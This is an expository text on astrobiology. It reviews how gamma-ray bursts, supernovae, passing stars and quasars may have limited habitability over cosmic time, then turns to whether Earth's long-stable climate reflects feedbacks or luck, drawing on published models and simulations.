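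Researchers usually call a burst lethal if it delivers at least 100 kJ/m². That corresponds to a global ozone loss of about 35%, which earlier work assumed would cause a mass extinction. The threshold is a reasonable guess, but it is not based on any extinction known to be linked to a burst.

### How often a lethal burst strikes

Piran and Jimenez estimated how many lethal bursts Earth should have received. They used the observed rate of bursts in the nearby universe and the bursts' luminosity function, which gives the number of bursts at each brightness. They multiplied the rate by the volume of space per galaxy like ours to get the rate for the Milky Way. Like Annis's rate, it already allows for the bursts' narrow beams.

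They then spread the bursts over the Galaxy's disc in proportion to its stars, whose density falls by a factor of e every 2.15 kpc from the centre. The expected number of lethal bursts at a planet is

*N* = ∫ *φ*(*L*) *p*(*d*, *R*) d*L*

Here *φ*(*L*) is the number of bursts with luminosity *L* in the period considered, *d* is the greatest distance from which such a burst delivers the lethal fluence, and *p* is the fraction of the disc's stars within that distance of a planet at radius *R*. Most of the danger comes from fairly bright bursts that can deliver 100 kJ/m² from about 5 kpc away, because fainter bursts threaten too small an area and brighter ones are too rare.

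Piran and Jimenez also cut the rate to a tenth, because long bursts, the dangerous kind, occur mostly in small galaxies with few heavy elements, and only about 10% of the Milky Way's younger stars have similarly few. With that correction, the chance that at least one burst of a given fluence has struck Earth is as follows.

| Fluence | Last 500 Myr | Last 1 Gyr | Last 5 Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ/m² | 95% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
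| 100 kJ/m² | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 kJ/m² | 4% | 7% | 25% |

Without the correction, the chance of a 100 kJ/m² burst in the last 500 Myr would be 90% instead of 50%.

The chances rise more slowly with time than a single known rate would imply. With such a rate, a 50% chance of a burst striking in 500 Myr would mean a 75% chance in 1 Gyr and 99.9% in 5 Gyr. The slower rise probably reflects uncertainty about the rate, which Piran and Jimenez included by running the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs.

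Li and Zhang (2015), in *Can Life Survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the High-Redshift Universe?*, used a different luminosity function and a different correction for metals. They expected 0.93 lethal bursts at Earth in 500 Myr, or about a 60% chance of at least one. By this estimate, a lethal burst has more likely than not struck Earth since animals became common, but it would not be surprising if none had.

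### The late Ordovician extinction

If a burst did strike Earth, the late Ordovician mass extinction, about 445 Myr ago, is the event usually suggested as its result. Melott, Lieberman and colleagues proposed this link in *Did a gamma-ray burst initiate the late Ordovician mass extinction?*, but called it only a "credible working hypothesis". The extinction came in two pulses, 0.5 to 2 Myr apart, and geologists usually attribute it to a sudden ice age followed by rapid warming.

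Melott and colleagues agreed that cooling contributed to the extinctions but thought ultraviolet light could help explain which species died. Trilobites, which were marine arthropods, were 1.5 times as likely to disappear when their larvae drifted in open water as when their larvae lived on the seabed. Species in shallow water did worse than those in deep water, and burrowing bivalves did better than those living on the surface of the seabed. Some of the extinctions may also have begun before the cooling.

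They also suggested that a burst could have started the ice age, because nitrogen dioxide is a brown gas that blocks some sunlight. From the 2015 simulation, Thomas and colleagues concluded that cooling was much less likely than earlier papers had assumed. The simulation accounted for the visible light that ozone absorbs. With less ozone, more of this light gets through, so after the first year the surface received as much visible light as before the burst, or more.

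Melott and Thomas (2008), in *Late Ordovician geographic patterns of extinction*, tested the idea by comparing simulated ultraviolet damage at different latitudes with extinction rates on three ancient continents. The two matched only if the burst struck near the South Pole, no further north than 75° S. A burst from a random direction has less than a 2% chance of striking there. The match is also weak evidence because they had only three continents to fit and could choose the burst's latitude. A better test would be to look at places that were then north of the equator, such as parts of north China, where they predicted that life would have escaped the first pulse.

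Physical traces of a burst would be hard to find. Unless cosmic rays arrive with it, a burst leaves no known long-lived radioactive atoms, and the nitrates it produces dissolve in water. Thomas, Jackman and colleagues noted that a layer of iridium or plutonium-244 would be evidence against a burst, since iridium points to an asteroid and plutonium-244 to a nearby supernova. The idea therefore remains a hypothesis that is easier to refute than to confirm.

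### Sterilisation, extinction and delay

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, asked what it would take to kill tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive a few minutes at 150 °C and decades at −20 °C. A few metres of water shields them so well that the oceans would boil before radiation killed them. Heating Earth's oceans by 100 °C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, which corresponds to a fluence about 40 million times the lethal threshold. Only a burst within about 14 parsecs (45 light-years) could deliver that much.

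Sloan and colleagues put the chance of such a burst at about 3 in 10 billion per Gyr. This is too low because they reduced the rate to allow for narrow beams, but their starting rate already allowed for them. Without the second reduction, the chance is about 2 in a million per Gyr, which is still negligible.

Gamma-ray bursts almost never sterilise planets. They could still delay intelligence, because a planet where only tardigrades survived would be far from evolving intelligent life. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026) investigated this possibility in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability* by examining when the ancestors of humans were vulnerable to bursts.

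Some researchers argue that before about 550 Myr ago the atmosphere had too little oxygen for a lasting ozone layer, so life at that time coped without one. Our ancestors then lived in water until 375 to 350 Myr ago. From some point between 300 and 250 Myr ago, they mostly burrowed or came out at night, which protected them from predators and would also have shielded them from ultraviolet light. Mammals returned to daylight only between about 66 and 52 Myr ago. Our ancestors were therefore exposed to ultraviolet light for between 100 and 200 Myr of the last 540 Myr.

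The gamma rays themselves add little to the danger because they strike only one side of the planet, and the continents have usually been too spread out for one burst to hit nearly all the land. Even when the land was most tightly clustered, a burst had only a 5.8% chance of hitting 90% of it.

Sade and colleagues read an average of 0.88 lethal bursts at Earth per 500 Myr from Piran and Jimenez's curves. The average falls to 0.35 over 200 Myr of exposure and about 0.18 over 100 Myr. The chance of avoiding any lethal burst is about 41% over 500 Myr, 70% over 200 Myr and 84% over 100 Myr. Sade and colleagues conclude that Earth "no longer stands out" as lucky, although avoiding a burst with a 41% chance would not have been remarkable luck either.

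One weakness of Sade and colleagues' argument, which they recognise, is that hiding from the Sun would not have saved our ancestors if the plants and animals they ate had died. Another is that their dates apply to a single line of descent, and land animals on another planet may never have spent 200 Myr hiding from dinosaurs. On the other hand, the team probably overestimated the harm from each burst, because they applied the 91% ozone loss to the whole atmosphere.

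They expect life to recover from a burst within tens of Myr, and to need at most about 100 Myr to regain what it lost. One such delay is minor, so bursts could hold back civilisations only by striking many times in a row, each time before life had recovered.

A simple calculation gives the burst rate this would require. Suppose intelligence needs an uninterrupted time *T* to evolve from the survivors of a burst, and every lethal burst restarts this process. If lethal bursts strike at random with average rate *r*, the average wait for intelligence is (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The table uses the burst rates implied by the risk zones of Sade and colleagues.

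| Distance from the Galaxy's centre | Lethal bursts per Gyr | Average wait if *T* is 100 Myr | Average wait if *T* is 200 Myr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 kpc (Earth) | 1.8 | 109 Myr | 240 Myr |
| 5.5 kpc | 2.5 | 114 Myr | 259 Myr |
| 2.2 kpc | 5 | 130 Myr | 344 Myr |
| 0.6 kpc (extrapolated) | 15 | 232 Myr | 1,270 Myr |

At Earth's distance, bursts add only about 9 Myr to a wait of 100 Myr and 40 Myr to Annis's 200 Myr. The delays grow steeply once several bursts fall within *T*. At twenty times Earth's rate, the average wait would be about 0.9 Gyr if *T* is 100 Myr and about 30 Gyr if *T* is 200 Myr. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that each burst wipes out all progress since the last one.

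### The inner Galaxy and the early universe

Piran and Jimenez drew much stronger conclusions, because they treated a single lethal burst within 1 Gyr as enough to make a region inhospitable. They put the chance of such a burst at 95% or more for planets near the centre of the Galaxy. The abstract of their preprint gives the radius of this zone as 4 kpc, but the main text gives 2 kpc. The smaller figure fits better with their estimate that the zone holds a quarter of the Galaxy's stars, because in their model of the disc about a quarter of the stars lie within 2 kpc of the centre and more than half within 4 kpc.

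Sade and colleagues classed a region as moderately risky if they expected between 0.5 and 1.5 lethal bursts there while land animals were exposed. That region extends to 5.5 kpc from the galactic centre for 200 Myr of exposure and to 2.2 kpc for 100 Myr. Earth is well outside it in both cases.

Piran and Jimenez also concluded that life like Earth's could not exist at redshifts above 0.5. Redshift measures how much cosmic expansion has stretched light on its way to us, so higher redshifts mean earlier times, and 0.5 corresponds to about 5 Gyr ago, when the universe was about 8.6 Gyr old. They reasoned that bursts were more frequent then and that galaxies were two to four times smaller in radius, so even their outskirts were not safe. If they are right, the universe became safe for complex life only shortly before the Sun formed, and humanity could easily be among the first civilisations.

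They based this on general trends and did not repeat their Milky Way calculation for distant galaxies. Li and Zhang did a similar calculation, using more than two million observed galaxies and a simulated sample. They called a galaxy benign if a planet at the radius enclosing half its stars would receive fewer than one lethal burst per 500 Myr. About half of galaxies met this standard at a redshift of 1.5 (about 9.5 Gyr ago), and about 10% did at a redshift of 3 (about 11.5 Gyr ago). The standard is strict enough that the Milky Way fails it, with 2.9 bursts per 500 Myr at that radius. Earth receives fewer because it lies further out.

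The dates also weaken the argument. Earth took about 4.2 Gyr to produce vertebrates that lived on land, and before then bursts posed little danger to life in the water. A planet on the same schedule would have had land vertebrates 5 Gyr ago only if it had formed more than 9 Gyr ago. Lineweaver's average Earth-like planet, formed 6.4 Gyr ago, would have had them from about 2.2 Gyr ago. Even with Annis's steep decline in the burst rate, bursts were only about 2.4 times as frequent then as now. By the formula above, that would lengthen a 200 Myr wait by about 115 Myr on average, a small part of the planet's 1.8 Gyr head start over Earth.

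## A simulation of cosmic dangers from the early universe to today

Besides gamma-ray bursts, supernovae can harm nearby planets, passing stars can disturb a planet's orbit, and quasars can strip away its air. A quasar is the very bright centre of a galaxy, powered by gas falling into a giant black hole. Galaxies have changed a great deal over time, so a fair comparison of these dangers has to follow galaxies from the beginning. Barnes and colleagues used a galaxy simulation called EAGLE, which does this for a cube of the universe that is now about 330 million light-years across. EAGLE tracks dark matter, gas, stars and black holes, and each of its star particles represents a million stars or more.

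### Adding up habitable time

The model adds up the time that planets have had in which life could exist. For each star particle, Barnes and colleagues multiplied five quantities:

1. the number of stars
2. the fraction of them still burning hydrogen steadily, as the Sun does
3. the chance that such a star has a habitable planet, which depends on its metals and follows Lineweaver's curve
4. the average time since the planet formed or last lost all its life
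5. the chance that nothing has made the planet permanently uninhabitable

The sum over all star particles is the "habitable time". Multiplying it by the chance per year that life arises on a habitable planet would give the expected number of observers, but the calculation omits that chance because nobody knows it. A planet's first billion years therefore count as much as its fifth billion. Habitable time is thus a better guide to where life arises than to where civilisations do, since a civilisation may need 4 Gyr without interruption.

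### Sterilised planets and ruined planets

Barnes and colleagues separate events that kill all life on a planet from events that also stop life from ever returning. They call the first kind an "extinction", meaning a complete sterilisation rather than a mass extinction. The impact thought to have formed the Moon would have sterilised Earth, yet life appeared afterwards. They call the second kind, such as the loss of a planet's air and oceans, a "razing". In the model, a sterilised planet's accumulated time resets to zero, while a razed planet is removed from the total along with all its accumulated time.

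For explosions, the simulation uses thresholds rounded to the nearest power of ten, 10^14 erg/cm² for sterilisation and 10^17 erg/cm² for razing. The sterilisation threshold is about a fortieth of the fluence needed to boil Earth's oceans.

| Danger | Sterilises a planet | Razes a planet |
|---|---|---|
| Core-collapse supernova | within 0.3 pc | within 0.01 pc |
| Type Ia supernova | within 0.3 pc | within 0.01 pc |
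| Gamma-ray burst, inside its beam | within 12 pc | within 0.4 pc |
| Passing star | not applicable | if it makes the planet's orbit very elongated |
| Quasar | not applicable | if its radiation, added up over time, can remove an atmosphere like Earth's |

The danger from core-collapse supernovae, the explosions of massive stars, depends on how fast stars are forming nearby. Type Ia supernovae are explosions of white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of smaller stars. In the model, they occur over billions of years after the stars form, so the danger from them depends mostly on how many stars are nearby.

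### How the dangers changed

Core-collapse supernovae at redshifts between 5 and 8 caused the early peak of close to one sterilisation per Gyr. The rate depends on how densely packed the star formation is. The nucleus of the nearby galaxy M82 is forming stars unusually fast, yet the formula of Barnes and colleagues gives only 0.04 sterilisations per Gyr there. The early average therefore implies surroundings about 25 times as intense as M82's nucleus. For a galaxy like today's Milky Way, the formula gives about 10^−5 per Gyr.

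The Milky Way figure agrees with an independent count of nearby massive stars. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) puts the rate of core-collapse supernovae within 20 pc of Earth at 2.0 to 2.5 per Gyr. Scaling this rate by the cube of the distance gives a chance of about 7 or 8 in a million per Gyr of a supernova within 0.3 pc.

The early peak did little lasting harm. It lasted only about 0.6 Gyr, and few planets existed at the time. *The habitability of the Universe through 13 billion years of cosmic time* (Dayal, Ward and Cockell, 2016) uses a formula for the growth of stellar mass which implies that only about 1% of today's stellar mass had formed by redshift 5. A planet that lost its microbes 1 Gyr after the Big Bang also had nearly 13 Gyr left for new ones to arise.

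Dangerous encounters with passing stars, the main danger of the last 5 to 6 Gyr, may be more frequent than the model's 10^−4 per Gyr, because EAGLE cannot resolve the crowded clusters where most stars form and where encounters are closer. Kaib (2018), in *Galactic Effects on Habitability*, gives reasons to think that the clusters are fairly safe too. A star would have to pass within about 100 AU (100 times the Earth–Sun distance) to destabilise a set of giant planets like the Solar System's, which could in turn disrupt an Earth-like planet. Even in a very dense cluster, a star would come within 225 AU of a planetary system only about once every 250 Myr, and most clusters disperse within 10 Myr.

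Kaib also argues that the strongest comet shower of the past 540 Myr probably did not cause a mass extinction. That weakens one of the alternatives to gamma-ray bursts that Ćirković and Vukotić suggested.

The Milky Way is a typical habitable galaxy in the model. Habitable time per unit of ordinary matter is greatest in galaxies whose total mass, including dark matter, is 10^11 to 10^12 times the Sun's, and the Milky Way is at the upper end of that range. Conditions for planets are best between about 1 and 10 kpc from a galaxy's centre, and the Sun is at 8.2 kpc. There are too few metals farther out. Explosions are more common closer in, but they reduce habitable time only mildly.

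### Why the gain in habitable time has slowed

In the model, habitable time has been building up more slowly for the last few Gyr, whereas it should now be building up faster than ever if the universe had only recently become safe. Barnes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to catastrophes, because it disappears when they leave them out. Without them, each solar mass of ordinary matter gains a roughly steady 7 Myr of habitable time per Gyr.

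Explosions and passing stars are far too rare to be the cause. Every Gyr, a planet's clock gains 1 Gyr and loses, on average, its current reading times the disaster rate. With 10 Gyr on the clock and a rate of 10^−4 per Gyr, the loss is 0.1% of the gain.

The total loss in the model must be much larger than that. At a steady 7 Myr per Gyr, the last 5 Gyr alone would have produced 35 Myr of habitable time per solar mass. With catastrophes included, all of cosmic history produces only about 20 Myr.

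Quasars are the most likely cause, although Barnes and colleagues do not say so. They left quasars out of their comparison of rates because they found razing to be rare. Yet they report that quasars have stripped the air from 5–30% of habitable planets in galaxies of 10^12 to 10^13 solar masses. Razing an old planet has a large effect because it removes all the habitable time the planet has accumulated. If quasars razed 1% of 8-Gyr-old planets every Gyr, the total habitable time of those planets would grow 8% more slowly.

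The distance at which a quasar can strip a planet's atmosphere grows with the square root of the mass that its black hole swallows. By this formula, a black hole that swallows 10 million solar masses strips atmospheres like Earth's out to about 340 pc, and one that swallows 100 million does so out to about 1 kpc. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would have had to swallow about 6 billion solar masses to strip Earth's atmosphere, but its mass is only about 4 million solar masses. Quasars therefore mainly endanger planets in the inner parts of galaxies with large black holes.

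Barnes and colleagues suspect that 5–30% is too high. The simulation may make black holes grow too fast, and the long intervals between its saved snapshots may exaggerate how long quasars stay active. But even 30% looks too small to explain the gap between 35 Myr and 20 Myr, so the cause of the slowdown remains unsettled. If the quasar model is at fault, the gain may have been steady instead of falling, but it would still show no recent surge.

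### How close is too close

The low sterilisation rates depend on a very high threshold for lethal radiation. Barnes and colleagues count a planet as sterilised only if it receives at least 10^14 erg/cm², a million times the 10^8 erg/cm² (100 kJ/m²) that researchers use for serious ozone loss. Fluence falls with the square of distance, so a millionfold higher threshold makes the lethal distance a thousand times shorter. Their gamma-ray burst sterilises planets within 12 pc but would damage ozone layers out to 12 kpc, farther than the Sun is from the centre of the Galaxy. The typical burst that Thomas and colleagues simulate does the same damage only out to 2 kpc. The distances differ mainly because Barnes and colleagues assume a narrower beam, which gives an upper limit on the burst's reach.

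This scaling fails for supernovae because most of the energy it counts is the motion of debris, not radiation. It would make them dangerous to ozone layers out to about 300 pc. According to *Near-Earth Supernova Explosions* (2019), the X-rays and gamma rays from a supernova 100 pc away are not catastrophic. Cosmic rays, the fast charged particles that arrive later, could deplete ozone for thousands of years, but nobody has identified clear harm to life from a supernova at that distance.

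Estimates of the distance at which a supernova could cause a mass extinction also vary widely. *Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024) calculates a distance of 18 pc or 3–8 pc from the cosmic-ray dose, depending on the particles' energy. It compares this with published figures of 8 and 20 pc for ozone loss and 20–50 pc for supernovae unusually bright in X-rays. Using 20 pc instead of 8 pc raises the estimated rate of lethal supernovae by a factor of 16.

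The table takes the census rate near the Sun and the early peak in the EAGLE model, and scales both by volume. *The Habitability of the Galactic Bulge* gives the distance at which a supernova boils a planet's oceans.

| Effect of the supernova | Distance | Supernovae per Gyr near Earth today | Supernovae per Gyr at the early peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boils the oceans | 0.04 pc | 2 in 100 million | 0.002 |
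| Kills all life, by the standard of Barnes and colleagues | 0.3 pc | 8 in a million | 1 |
| Doubles ultraviolet light at the surface | 8 pc | 0.16 | 19,000 |
| Destroys at least 40% of the ozone | 20 pc | 2.5 | 300,000 |

Supernovae within 0.3 pc are therefore a negligible danger, but Earth has probably faced several within 20 pc. The rates are uncertain too, since Kaib quotes about one supernova per Gyr within 8 pc, six times the census-based figure. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* suggests that a nearby supernova could have caused the late Ordovician extinction, the late Devonian extinction 372 Myr ago, or both. The rate is high enough for this, but *Near-Earth Supernova Explosions* notes that nobody has yet found a distinctive trace of such a close explosion in the rocks.

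### When did the universe become safe?

Models from before the EAGLE study disagree about this, mainly because they define safety differently.

Dayal and colleagues find that the universe is 2.5 to 20 times more habitable today than it was 4 Gyr ago, when life first appeared on Earth. They divide the number of planets at each date by the amount of harmful radiation, or by the share of space that it affects. Neither version has a threshold, so doubling the radiation halves habitability even when the dose is too low to do harm. The model therefore shows a steady improvement and can't be used to identify a date when planets became safe.

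Two other choices exaggerate the improvement or the role of supernovae in it. One version uses the average radiation across the whole universe, which falls partly because space is expanding. Galaxies do not expand with space, so this part of the fall does not make a planet safer if its main danger is a nearby supernova. Dayal and colleagues acknowledge that they spread radiation and stars evenly through the universe. They also count the full energy of each supernova, 99% of which leaves as neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. They find that supernovae produce about a hundred times as much harmful radiation as gamma-ray bursts, but without the neutrinos the two would be roughly equal.

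Gobat and Hong (2016), in *Evolution of galaxy habitability*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They calculate that a Type Ia supernova must be within 0.3 pc, and a core-collapse one within 0.5 pc, to heat a planet so much that it leaves its star's habitable zone, the range of distances where water can stay liquid. These limits are close to the distance in the EAGLE model, although the reasoning is different. Because they are so short, supernovae hardly matter, and the average habitability of galaxies has barely changed in 8 Gyr.

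Gobat and Hong also modelled civilisations, requiring a planet to stay habitable for 4.5 Gyr and adding a mass extinction, with 50 Myr to recover, whenever a supernova explodes within 8 pc. In this version, the rate at which civilisations occur in galaxies like the Milky Way peaked about 4 Gyr ago. They calculate that humanity can come before most of the Galaxy's civilisations only if fewer than about 7 in 10 billion suitable planets produce one, or if evolution typically takes more than 8 Gyr. This is stronger evidence against a recent start than the EAGLE result, because it allows for mass extinctions and the time that evolution needs.

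In *Exploring the Cosmic Evolution of Habitability with Galaxy Merger Trees*, Stanway, Hoskin and colleagues (2017) followed simulated galaxies as they grew and merged. Using thresholds based on ozone loss, they counted a star as irradiated if a supernova exploded within 8 pc, a gamma-ray burst pointed at it from within 1 kpc, or an active black hole lay within 100 pc. In the simulation, about 18% of stars were irradiated in the last 260 Myr, mostly by gamma-ray bursts. At redshift 0.5, about 5 Gyr ago, half of all stars were irradiated within about 200 Myr, and at redshifts above 2, more than 10 Gyr ago, over 95% were.

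This result supports a violent past much better than the EAGLE model does, but it depends on uncertain lethal distances. Stanway and colleagues found that the share of stars irradiated by bursts today varies by a factor of about six across the plausible range of burst properties. Raising the lethal distance of a supernova from 8 to 12 pc would make supernovae as harmful as bursts.

Galaxies also differed greatly from one another. In a simulated galaxy group similar to the Milky Way's, Stanway and colleagues calculated the share of stars that could host planets and had gone 1 Gyr without irradiation. In some galaxies of every size, this share had stayed above 40% for 6 Gyr, and in a few for as long as 10 Gyr. In the galaxy most like the Milky Way, it was only 3%.

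Some small galaxies became calm even earlier. Ciabattini, Salvadori and Testi (2025), in *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?*, studied 11 dwarf galaxies near the Milky Way. The faintest formed more than three-quarters of their stars at least 13 Gyr ago and then stopped. Core-collapse supernovae ended about 30 Myr later because no new massive stars were forming, and more than 80% of the stars formed in the first billion years have had no lethal event nearby since.

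It is uncertain whether those stars have planets, because they contain so few metals. If rocky planets can form with a tenth of the Sun's iron or less, 0.1–10% of the stars in nearly all these galaxies might have had a safe planet for over 1 Gyr. If planets need about a quarter of the Sun's iron, the faintest galaxies have none. These galaxies each contain at most about 100,000 solar masses of stars, so they add few planets to the total. They show that how calm a galaxy is depends on when it stops forming stars, and some stopped soon after the universe began.

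### What remains of the idea that the calm is recent

Sterilisation cannot have held civilisations back until recently, because it had become negligible before the Sun formed.

Mass extinctions are a more serious possibility, and supernovae may matter more here than gamma-ray bursts. In the EAGLE model, passing stars overtook supernovae as the main cause of sterilisation about 5 to 6 Gyr ago, so the sterilisation rate from supernovae was then at most about 10^−4 per Gyr. Scaling by volume gives at most 2 supernovae per Gyr within 8 pc of an average planet, and at most 30 per Gyr within 20 pc. Annis assumed that intelligence needs 200 Myr without a setback and that every lethal event undoes all progress.

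| Lethal distance and date | Supernovae per Gyr | Average wait for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pc, 5–6 Gyr ago | at most 2 | at most 250 Myr |
| 20 pc, 5–6 Gyr ago | at most 30 | at most 13 Gyr |
| 20 pc, near Earth today | 2.5 | 260 Myr |

If supernovae are lethal only within 8 pc, they had ceased to be a serious obstacle before the Sun formed. Stanway and colleagues found that half of all stars at about that time were irradiated within 200 Myr, which would also mean an average wait of only about 290 Myr if the events struck at random. If the lethal distance is 20 pc, the average planet could have waited almost as long as the universe has existed, while Earth today would wait only slightly longer than the minimum. A recent transition of the kind Annis proposed is therefore possible, but only if supernovae are lethal out to about 20 pc, the rate was near its upper limit, and each one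 erases all progress towards intelligence.

The last condition is doubtful, because life on Earth has built on what survived its mass extinctions. If intelligence needs 100 Myr instead of 200 Myr, the longest average wait in the table drops from 13 Gyr to about 0.6 Gyr. Even with a long average wait, some planets would escape: at 30 supernovae per Gyr, about 1 planet in 400, or 2.5 million in every billion, would get through any given 200 Myr without one. So supernovae could have made civilisations rarer in the past, but they could not have prevented them altogether.

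## Whether Earth's stable climate was luck

A planet can also become uninhabitable if its climate runs out of control. Earth has had liquid water and life for more than 3 Gyr, even though the Sun has become about 30% brighter over that time. If nothing else had changed, either the early oceans would have frozen or today's would be boiling. The Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, calls this puzzle the "habitability problem". Earth also survived large impacts, and ice ages that covered nearly the whole planet, once more than 2 Gyr ago and again about 700 Myr ago. Mars, by contrast, probably had liquid water on its surface and lost it.

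Earth's climate is fragile because the air and oceans hold little carbon compared with the amount that passes through them. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas, and chemical reactions with rock remove it. Tyrrell cites a calculation that the oceans would freeze within a few million years if removal exceeded supply by 25%, and would boil away within a few tens of millions of years if supply exceeded removal by as much.

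### The weathering thermostat

Most researchers think that the carbonate-silicate cycle has kept the temperature in check. It works as follows.

1. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes slightly acidic.
2. The rain dissolves silicate rocks such as granite: CaSiO₃ + H₂O + 2CO₂ → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + SiO₂.
3. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they form calcium carbonate, mostly in shells: Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + H₂O + CO₂. Of every two molecules of carbon dioxide that the rock took up, one returns to the air and one stays in the carbonate.
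4. Moving plates drag some of the carbonate into the Earth's interior, where heat turns it back into carbon dioxide, and volcanoes release the gas.

When the climate gets warmer and wetter, rock weathers faster. This removes more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet again. If the planet freezes, weathering almost stops, and volcanic carbon dioxide builds up until the ice melts.

Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, looked for this thermostat in temperature records covering up to 66 Myr. Without a thermostat, temperature wanders at random, and its typical change grows with the square root of the time interval. A thermostat stops this growth. In the records, the typical change stayed about the same for all intervals between 4,000 and 400,000 years, which fits the roughly 100,000 years that weathering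 needs to respond. This is the best direct evidence that the thermostat works.

Over intervals longer than 400,000 years, temperature changes grow again, as if at random. Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that weathering still pulls the temperature towards a set point, but that the set point itself moves as mountains rise or plants evolve, and nothing returns it to its earlier value.

In their illustrative model, the slow drift in temperature is typically 0.0015 °C times the square root of the time in years, or about 12 °C over 66 Myr and 82 °C over 3 Gyr. If life needs an average temperature between −10 and 60 °C and the planet starts in the middle of this range, a rough calculation gives it about a 1 in 700 chance of staying within the range for 3 Gyr. If the drift is half as large, the chance is about 23%. The true chance could be well below the first figure or well above the second, because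 the calculation extrapolates from 66 Myr of data to a period 45 times as long.

The thermostat may also be weaker than its discoverers thought. In the original 1981 model, weathering speeds up by about 15% for each degree of warming. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025), in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, quote a recent estimate of only 3.2%. If volcanoes doubled their output of carbon dioxide, the planet would have to warm by about 5 °C for weathering to match it at 15% per degree, but by about 22 °C at 3.2%.

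Weathering also needs fresh rock, since soils gradually run out of reactive minerals. Coy and colleagues simulated a lifeless Earth whose continents collide at random, raising mountains that erode and expose new rock. When collisions were the only source of fresh rock, the planet either became too hot for complex life or swung between extremes. They conclude that a lasting thermostat probably needs other sources too, such as windblown dust, erosion by glaciers or weathering of the sea floor.

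### Regulation by life

The Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, holds that life keeps the planet habitable. Life has changed the climate, often in helpful ways. Microbes probably filled the early atmosphere with methane, which warmed the Earth while the Sun was faint, and land plants later sped up weathering as the Sun grew brighter. Coy and colleagues cite models suggesting that life's effects on weathering may have prevented global ice ages during the last 541 Myr.

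It is hard to explain why life would regulate a planet for its own good. The standard objection, set out in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems* (2013), is that natural selection does not act on planets, and that organisms that put resources into regulation would lose out to "cheats" that benefited without contributing. The ExoGaia simulations have since shown that life can stabilise a planet's climate under certain conditions. But *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) argues that lasting habitability may not require life, because the exchange of water and carbon between a planet's interior and its surface may be enough.

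Life can also make the climate less stable. Tyrrell blames extreme ice ages on the first microbes to produce oxygen and on the first forests. Hülse and Ridgwell (2025), in *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate*, found another way. Dead organic matter buried in the seabed takes carbon with it. When the water is short of oxygen, sediments release more phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds further growth and burial. In their model, this process can outweigh weathering after a large release of carbon dioxide, cooling the planet below its starting temperature.

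Chopra and Lineweaver's "Gaian bottleneck", described in *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* (2026), is a compromise. Life can stabilise a climate, but it has to become established before the young planet overheats or freezes, and Earth may have been lucky at that stage.

### Waltham's lucky planet

In *Space Oddity* (2014), the geologist David Waltham puts far more weight on luck. He accepts that weathering acts as a thermostat but thinks it too weak to explain billions of years of good weather. He concludes, "There is no climate control, there is only good luck".

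Waltham's first argument rests on 22 studies of past climates, which found that the Earth warms by 0.3 to 1.9 °C for each extra watt of heating per square metre. Without feedbacks, the figure would be 0.3 °C. Since the estimates lie at or above this, he infers that the feedbacks amplify warming overall. But these estimates count an increase in greenhouse gases as part of the heating, and weathering works by changing the amount of carbon dioxide. The studies are good evidence that water vapour and ice amplify warming, but they provide little evidence about the strength of weathering.

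Waltham's second argument is harder to answer. Without feedbacks, the brightening Sun should have warmed the Earth by about 30 °C, yet the sparse evidence suggests that the Earth has cooled. A thermostat can reduce warming but should not reverse it. He therefore thinks that changes in life and geology happened to cool the planet at about the rate that the Sun warmed it. On most planets the two rates would not match, and no observers would evolve there.

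Another explanation for the cooling requires less luck. In models that Waltham himself cites in a later review, carbon dioxide declines over Earth's history as the interior cools and sinking plates carry carbon into the mantle. If a climate thermostat also operates, this decline need not match the Sun's brightening so closely for the climate to stay stable.

That review, *Is Earth Special?*, examines eight features that might make Earth unusually habitable, including the Moon, the oceans, the magnetic field and plate tectonics. Waltham found no convincing evidence of selection for any of them, where selection means that a feature is rare and that observers need it. Moderately rare features could still be very rare in combination. If observers needed a dozen independent features, each found on one planet in ten, only one planet in 10¹² would have them all, and the Galaxy has about 2 × 10¹¹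 planets.

Waltham did find one hint of observer selection. Earth should keep liquid water for about 6.5 Gyr in total, a stable axis for about 7.5 Gyr, and its magnetic field and plate tectonics for about 10 Gyr each. If such periods are usually too short for observers to evolve, then on the rare planets with observers they should all be just long enough, and therefore similar. This argument works only if periods this long are unusual, which nobody has shown. Waltham concluded that we still do not know whether Earth is a typical rocky planet.

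### Tyrrell's 100,000 planets

Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets to find out whether luck, stability or both decide which planets stay habitable. Each planet had its own random set of feedbacks, which determined how fast it warmed or cooled at each temperature, and a slow warming or cooling trend to represent influences such as a brightening star. A planet stayed habitable only if its temperature remained between −10 and 60 °C for 3 billion years.

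Tyrrell simulated every planet 100 times, with the same feedbacks but a new starting temperature and new disturbances, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. On average, a run had about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C.

Of the 10 million runs, 1.45% succeeded. If only luck mattered, every planet would have the same 1.45% chance on each run. If only stability mattered, 1,450 planets would succeed every time and the rest never would. The table compares these two extremes with the results.

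| | Luck alone | Stability alone | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that succeeded at least once | about 77,000 | 1,450 | 8,710 |
| Planets that succeeded in all 100 runs | 0 | 1,450 | 1 |
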